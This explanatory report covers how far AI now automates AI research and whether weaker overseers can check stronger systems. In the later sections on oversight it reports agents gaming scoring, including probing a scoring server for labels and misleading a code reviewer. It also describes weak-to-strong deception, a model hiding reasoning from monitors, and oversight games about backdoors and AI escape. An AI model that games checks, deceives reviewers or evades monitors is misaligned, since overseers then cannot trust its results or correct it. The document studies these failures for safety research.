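Cunningham and colleagues describe an even more extreme possibility, in which better algorithms help only until they match the available compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of training compute. Its AI's capabilities would rise until algorithmic efficiency also reached 100, and further discoveries would not help until the company got more chips.

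They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. Apart from academics with few chips, hardly anyone had much reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. Automated researchers at a company whose compute had stopped growing would have a strong reason to look. Past data can't show how much they would find, because leading developers have never worked under that constraint for long.

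### Shorter training runs

Forethought's idea of shortening training runs as algorithms improve is plausible because developers choose how long a run lasts, weighing an earlier finish against the better model a longer run would produce. During an intelligence explosion, a model that took three months to train might be out of date by the time it was ready, so shorter runs would become more attractive.

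If algorithms became four times as efficient with each new model, a company could train each model with twice the effective compute of the last in half the time. If the first run took three months, the next would take six weeks and the one after that three weeks. Five runs would take less than six months in total, and so would any larger number.

But researchers would also have to find each fourfold improvement in half the time the last one took. Shorter runs can stop training time from holding back an acceleration, but they can't produce one if research is slowing down.

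Shorter training runs also make the dependence on scale worse. On the same chips, a run half as long uses half as much compute, so an algorithm that works best in large runs loses part of its advantage. A company might therefore have to choose between training quickly and getting the full benefit of its best ideas. It could partly avoid this choice by improving existing models through post-training.

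### Whether data would run out

Better data may account for much of the progress that people credit to algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably still do better on material that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

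Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea on small models. They took seven published training recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations. They scored these models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

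The balance could be different in leading models. Patel and Han point out that small networks have little capacity to spare for low-quality data, so they benefit most from careful filtering. Many improvements to training recipes also kept very large runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up as a saving in small runs.

If data has been this important, the loop could slow as the supply of good human writing runs out. The datasets in the experiment were mostly different selections from the same collection of web pages, and filtering a fixed collection can only improve it so much. But Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could make progress on data quickly by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering brings a one-off gain but that post-training data may be easier to expand, partly because AI could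 help design the practice tasks.

Forethought doubts that the amount of data would be the main problem, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment and better algorithms often need less of it. Getting good enough data is harder. Companies now pay experts such as former investment bankers to demonstrate their work, but once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any person could. It might do this by thinking about each problem for longer, which would use more of the scarce compute.

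New techniques could cause a similar problem. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, and the AI might be worse than people at using its own invention. The AI could write new material, but today's models need so many examples to learn from that a few papers wouldn't be enough.

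Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they would delay each new generation by about the same proportion. Three steps that would otherwise take 6, 5 and 4 months would take 9, 7.5 and 6 months if each took 50 per cent longer. This conclusion depends on the proportion staying constant. If good data became harder to produce as AI moved further beyond human ability, the same steps might take 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times as long, or 9, 10 and 10 months, and progress would no longer accelerate.

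A shortage of data could also delay full automation. Forethought notes that there is plenty of code to learn from but much less material showing good judgement about which research to pursue.

### Growth spurts

Even with enough chips and data, the loop might produce only a short burst of progress, because AI improves one part of the process and not the rest. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute. Every month, AI doubles the efficiency of the part that uses 90 of them, but nobody finds a way to improve the part that uses the other 10.

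| Month | Cost of the run | Overall gain that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 82% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 69% |
| 3 | 21.3 | 53% |
| 4 | 15.6 | 36% |
| 5 | 12.8 | 22% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 12% |

After six months, the run is almost nine times cheaper, a gain that would take about two years if efficiency tripled annually. But its cost can't fall below 10, so little further improvement is possible. The rapid gains would end even sooner if the part that AI is improving reached its own limit.

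Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with new network designs, which researchers can often judge only after expensive training. The resulting spurt of progress would continue if AI then learned to improve the part of the process that was holding it back. Several spurts in a row could look much like steady acceleration, so one fast month is weak evidence about the next year. Companies could provide better evidence by reporting which parts of their training process AI is improving and each part's share of the total cost.

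### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had already learned most of what they could from the existing data and should run experiments instead. They suggested measuring how much progress comes from data and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They also suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieved.

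Patel and Han have since done the data experiment on a small scale, and Gundlach and colleagues have addressed part of the question about scale. Neither study used training runs as large as a leading company's, which few organisations could afford to repeat for an experiment. The test with random budgets would give the most direct evidence on the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure it, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies to run such a trial.

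Such a trial would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

The answers about doubling might not be very informative. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises output by 33 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to tell these apart. A hundred times the labour would double output if the elasticity is 0.5 and raise it thirtyfold if it is 2. No company could hire enough people to test this, but it could give ten AI systems that do research a fixed set of chips for their experiments, then give a thousand the same chips and compare how fast the algorithms improved.

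## How much AI research is automated now, and what it has sped up

Until somebody runs such a trial, most of the evidence about AI's part in AI research will come from companies' records of their own work. These records are much better evidence of how much work AI does than of how much that work speeds up progress.

### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90 per cent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure may be a little low, because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

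The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Few companies would have had an engineer work on this for four years, so the fixes were probably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of ordinary work.

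Anthropic also uses a Claude model to judge whether its staff's coding sessions succeeded without anyone correcting the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days.

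Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its leading models 52 times as fast. Speed is also easy to measure, so the test covers the kind of research that suits AI best.

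### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement as well. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It gave several Claude models the work up to that point and had each suggest a next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the suggested step or the researcher's own was better. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

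Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, and even a mediocre suggestion can be better than a known mistake, so that result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. With win rates of 64 and 20 per cent, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if the researchers had gone wrong in over two-thirds of them. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. But the judge was also a Claude model, and it may have preferred suggestions that resembled its own.

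Anthropic thinks Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing goals.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Counting lines of code leaves out most of what researchers do, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in developing leading AI models. The tasks fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Its scale for how far AI has automated each task runs from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI works without any human involvement).

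Anthropic applied this scale to its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which introduces an automation index based on the company's internal records. These records include Slack chat messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, a person describes the task in general terms and supervises while AI does most of it, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work.

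By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least level 3. None had reached level 5, where an AI system notices a problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it into use by itself.

The rise is steep partly because the index counts work only once it reaches a threshold. Suppose a typical task needed ten corrections from a person in February and two in August, and level 4 allows at most three. Nearly all such tasks would move from level 3 to level 4, so the share of work that Claude led would jump from almost none to almost all. A person would still have to supervise every task, and the improvement might have been just as large in the six months before February without showing up in the index.

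Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method that other companies could follow. A model might give Claude too much credit when people made the important decisions in unrecorded conversations. Newer models may also leave more detailed records, which would raise their rated share even if they did no more of the work.

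### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up.

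OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the three-quarters figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. It doesn't show that agents now do three-quarters of OpenAI's research, because three agents that each spend a day on a different version of an idea add three days to the total, even if the researcher uses only one version or abandons the idea.

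Other records suggest that agents are useful for more than writing code. Researchers now post fewer requests on one of the main channels for getting technical help from other teams, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help them fix their experiments. Researchers who run experiments were also each running more of them in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

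OpenAI found that agents generally became more successful between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task succeeded and to estimate how long it would have taken a person.

Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. He estimates that their success rate without help falls to 80 per cent on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and that the July result was similar to the average for the whole period. He compares these estimates with tests and forecasts of how well models do on coding tasks.

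| Tasks and models | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|
| Research tasks at OpenAI, without human help | About 15 minutes |
| METR's coding tasks, Mythos Preview | 3 hours |
| Extrapolation for GPT-5.6 Sol | About 4 hours |
| Extrapolation for GPT-6 Astra | About 11 hours |

Naam admits that the tasks aren't comparable, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Some of the gap probably comes from what counts as a success. Nobody can help the model in METR's tests, while a researcher working with an agent may correct it to save time or because she has changed her mind, even though the agent might have succeeded without her. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which could hide progress even among tasks of the same length. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and some of those were probably failures.

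The figures are good evidence that agents will not soon be able to run long projects alone. If an agent succeeds at 86 per cent of short steps and its failures are independent, it will complete ten steps without help only 22 per cent of the time. But a person working with the agent would have to help with only one or two of the ten steps on average, so the same success rate can save a researcher a lot of time and still be much too low for full automation.

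### How much faster the staff work

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should have excluded work like the four-year clean-up. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

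METR's own survey of May 2026 produced estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the fourfold figure more directly. It gives a low-confidence guess that AI helped Anthropic about as much as if its staff had worked 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also suggests that well-informed employees who had considered the question in some detail would give an answer closer to 1.5 than 4.

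By October 2026, the staff's own estimates had risen to about twelvefold. Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. A researcher who writes a program in one day instead of twelve may still wait a week for a colleague's decision or for chips to become free.

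### Eight times the code

The same difference between one person's task and a whole project explains how the amount of code can grow eightfold while progress speeds up much less. Suppose a project used to take a researcher 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes 5 hours, but the other work still takes 60. The project now takes 65 hours, so she can finish about 1.5 times as many projects in the same time.

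If staff account for a third of research effort, as their share of development costs suggests, total research effort rises by only about 15 per cent.

This example doesn't explain where all the extra code comes from. If the researcher finishes 1.5 times as many projects and each needs the same amount of code, she should write only 1.5 times as much. To write eight times as much, she would have to put about five times as much code into each project. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher speaking for himself, points out that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the amount of code only up to a limit. A reader commenting on his post calculates that the amount could at most double if researchers had spent half their time on other work.

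The eightfold rise therefore suggests that other work isn't a strict bottleneck, that much of the new code has little value, or both. Extra code can partly replace thinking. For example, a researcher who would once have spent a day choosing between two designs can now have an agent build both. But the extra designs may be worse on average, since people used to build only the ones they thought most promising. Another comment under Kwa's post describes testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones only about as often as before.

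Anthropic has similarly noticed that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. AI could still speed up progress substantially if it took over some of this other work. If AI also halved the 60 hours of other work in the example, the project would take 35 hours, and the researcher could finish almost three times as many projects. Total research effort would then rise by about 42 per cent.

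### Whether models are improving faster

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. Anthropic does this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results for about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch AI's public ones, because the internal and public results overlap very little.

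When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, its scores suggested a sudden acceleration, but the estimated size depended on the assumed start date. If the acceleration started with Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate. If it started with Opus 4.6 (February 2026), growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times the old rate. Mythos Preview gained about as many points in two months as earlier models had in six, and a single result like this greatly affects a trend measured over such a short time.

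*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. But Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration driven by AI. The system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 times.

METR's investigation of Anthropic from August to October went further because it included models the company hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR found that the pace had doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started to grow faster, which rules out one explanation for the doubling. KSL reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

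These results are more convincing than the polls because they measure the models rather than people's impressions. METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR accepts that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration would be a return to normal. The index could also miss future gains if AI starts to automate more kinds of research.

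Epoch AI's public index shows much less change. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. Both results could be right, because Anthropic had not yet released its best models, and a company that starts behind the leader can speed up without raising the highest score among all companies.

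Faster progress alone is weak evidence of automation. Epoch AI found that the highest score on the public index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, although AI was contributing little to research in 2024. Progress can therefore nearly double in speed for other reasons, such as a better training method.

METR guessed that AI caused 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, but this figure is a judgement and very uncertain. If it is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That is a little below the doubling that Anthropic uses to define "dramatic acceleration" in its assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thought, based on METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had already crossed this threshold.

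The estimates are consistent with either view. If the models were improving 1.5 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.4 times as fast. If they were improving 2.8 times as fast, the figure would be more than 2.4 times. In November, McCandlish said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat, he also promised a company report on the subject, including where Anthropic stood relative to its safety policy.

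### Better indicators

Some of this uncertainty would disappear if companies published other data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, because any single measure can mislead. The table shows six of them and the effort each would require.

| Indicator | What it would help people judge | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of staff productivity | Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research | Low |
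| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | The same | High |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital | How much research AI actually does | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | How much research AI does, and how much time people spend checking it | Moderate |
| Incidents in which AI subverts the research process | Whether people still control the research | Moderate |
| Later reviews of how well people's checks worked | Whether oversight catches the errors that matter | High |

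Chan and colleagues are particularly interested in what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more results than they can check.

Anthropic's September figures show why the later reviews would be useful. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, while people looked at only about 50 high-priority cases a week. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. Anthropic could find out by having people carefully check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed.

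Companies may not want to publish all the useful figures, since some could help their competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could use public sources to estimate some of the others, such as staff numbers and how companies divide their computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues have a shorter list, meant to show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They want to know how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, and they want the companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, data, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.

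Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies report the share of technical advances that AI produced. This would help measure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve, which is the least certain part of the loop. A company could list the changes that made its latest model better than the last, estimate how much each contributed and record whether a person or an AI system had the idea, designed the experiment and interpreted the result. Many advances would have several contributors, so some of the credit would be arbitrary. But if AI's share of the ideas rose from 5 per cent to 30 per cent between two models, that would be much stronger evidence of automated research than another eightfold rise in lines of code.

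## Whether weaker overseers can check stronger systems

If AI systems come to supply most of the ideas in alignment research, someone still has to decide which are right. The plan to have each generation of AI align the next works only if an overseer can judge the work of a system more capable than itself. Researchers have tested several methods for doing this, known as scalable oversight, on models of unequal ability.

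### Learning from a weaker teacher

OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to know how much a model could learn from flawed human ratings. It had no superhuman model to test, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues put a small model in the human's place. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and measured how far it outperformed its teacher:

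share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the large model gets when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the small model, acting as teacher, scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent. A student that scores 80 per cent has recovered two-thirds of the gap, and one that only copies its teacher has recovered none. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student taught by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap.

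Researchers still disagree about why this works. The student may be able to represent more than its teacher, or its training may stop before it has learned all the teacher's errors. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) proved that in some very simple networks the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. They also found conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

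Other work has been less encouraging. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the teacher has to be fairly good already, and that a student trained for too long learns the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students still do worse than models trained on correct answers, and that a teacher's confident errors do far more damage when the examples differ from those it was trained on. The paper proposes using the teacher's internal state to estimate which of its labels to trust.

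The kind of error raters make matters most for superhuman AI. If they misjudge one answer in ten at random, a student model can learn the general pattern and ignore the noise. But if they approve every backdoor they can't see, their errors are systematic, and a capable student may learn that pattern instead. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a related worry called weak-to-strong deception, in which the stronger model behaves well where its supervisor can see and badly elsewhere.

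Researchers also can't measure how well the method works on a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues could calculate the share recovered because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, researchers can't determine the ceiling needed to calculate that share.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave this research problem to AI agents (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five days for $18,000. But *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* reports that the gains didn't carry over to Anthropic's production models. The agents also repeatedly gamed the scoring. For example, one guessed the most common answers to mathematics problems, and another probed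 the scoring server for the correct labels. People could catch this because the experiment had correct answers to compare against.

### Debate

Another approach is to have AI systems expose each other's mistakes. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Suppose the question is whether a million lines of code contain a backdoor. The judge can't read them all, but the model that claims there is a backdoor has to point to a particular line, and the other model has to explain that line. The judge then needs to understand only the line in dispute. If the code is safe, the model defending it should be able to answer every accusation honestly.

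There is a mathematical argument that weaker overseers can check stronger systems. A judge who can check only short arguments could, in principle, use debate to settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that covers whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this guarantee covers the hardest cases of those problems, which even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve. People mostly need to check what an AI has learned from data, and the older theory doesn't deal with learning.

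Experiments suggest that judges do better with two debating models than with one model. Researchers use the term consultancy for a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, which is how most people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three studies in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

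In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41 per cent before a debate to only 58 per cent afterwards. On related topics it rose from 51 to 58 per cent, but the statistical test did not support a real effect. Debate sometimes made weaker AI judges more accurate and sometimes less. That is a problem for automated alignment research, which would involve far too many debates for people to judge them all.

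In other methods, a model criticises its own answers or breaks a hard question into easier ones that people can check. In recursive reward modelling, people train a model to judge work, and that model helps them train a better judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank these methods for agents doing open-ended work, because the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical and the evidence for checking each step of a model's reasoning comes mostly from mathematics and code.

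### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much a gap in ability matters. They had language models play four games in which one side acts as overseer and the other tries to defeat it. They measured general ability by each model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten votes out of eleven.

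They then estimated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The table gives the estimates for a final system 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
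| Mafia | Work with other players to find a hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is hardly better than guessing, even though it looks much better than the estimates for the other games. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

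In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained no overall advantage because they were arguing against each other. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did. Stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one. Even the best attackers won barely more than half their games against the weakest inspectors. The 10 per cent estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the trend to models stronger than those tested.

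The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The models were following instructions to deceive, and the escapes happened in a story generated by another model. In a real debate, the two debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge.

The formula behind the estimates is useful even if the numbers aren't. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but the chain then needs more of them. The table below applies the formula to made-up tasks in which extra ability helps both sides equally, again with the best number of steps.

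| Overseer's success against an equal | Final system 400 points stronger | 800 points stronger | 2,000 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 58% | 33% | 6% |
| 99% | 94% | 88% | 73% |

An overseer that beats an equal 99 per cent of the time can therefore take part in quite a long chain, but one that wins 91 per cent of the time can't. So it is very valuable to find tasks that are much easier to check than to cheat on. The formula also assumes that each success produces a fully trustworthy overseer for the next step. If a small flaw could get through several checks, the chain would be weaker than the table suggests.

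### Automated researchers with a score to improve

The most detailed trial of automated alignment research so far avoids this difficulty by giving the researchers a measurable target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure: sycophancy, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, deception, making unsupported claims, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting flaws in a goal, and concealing uncertainty.

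For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and, before seeing any results, wrote a short paper explaining it. Another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. All five agents could see the results and build on each other's ideas.

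A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it measured how much the method had closed the gap between the original score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 20 per cent. A method that left any benchmark unchanged would score zero, so agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

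The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models behaved better on nearly every fault in automated audits with a tool called Petri.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. Agents that started from a person's idea did no better than those that chose their own.

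The contest favoured the agents. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 they had tried and scored. Some of its lead is probably luck, since scores vary from one run to the next. The result is good evidence that trying and scoring many methods works on these problems, but weak evidence that the agents have better research judgement than the people. The agents' methods also varied little. For sycophancy, 98 per cent were versions of one published approach.

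A smaller experiment more closely resembled the plan for aligning successors. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit with only about 2,400 training examples. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent.

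That is an impressive result for so little data, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly six weeks of progress at the recent pace of about 16 points a year. The audit also provided a score, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to decide for itself whether its successor was safe.

### Why an open question is harder

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases they resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The monitors caught these attempts, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

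A harder problem is that benchmarks, like audits, miss faults that nobody thought to look for. If a superhuman system had a fault never seen in weaker models, automated researchers would have no benchmark score for it to improve. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Five agents can run 150 half-hour tests in two days, but if each test took two days, the same number would take them two months.

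Without a good way to score their work, researchers may not know that they have failed, which is why Bowkis and colleagues worry about misleading safety assessments. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research this hard to check. In the title of their first version, they said that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, but in the later title they limited this claim to failures that are already well characterised.

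### Reading the model's reasoning

Overseers can also check a model's work by reading its chain of thought, but this method is becoming less reliable. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, helped write a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a substantial decrease in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals about its behaviour.

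To test oversight of Astra, OpenAI has a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer a question about what Astra did. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a problem and check whether the second model can tell that the hint changed the answer. Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it writes less. Sometimes it writes almost nothing, and it can now do much more without writing out any steps. On some tests, even when Astra wrote more, its explanation was plausible but left out what had really influenced the answer.

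Astra is also far better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an odd rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra to think about something other than the question, it described a sunlit desk and still gave the right answer.

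In most of the tests where Astra avoided detection, it had instructions to do so, so these results don't show that it hides its plans in ordinary use. Monitors that could also see its actions caught far more. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed for a difficult problem. Astra also seemed better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, it took 34 seriously misaligned actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

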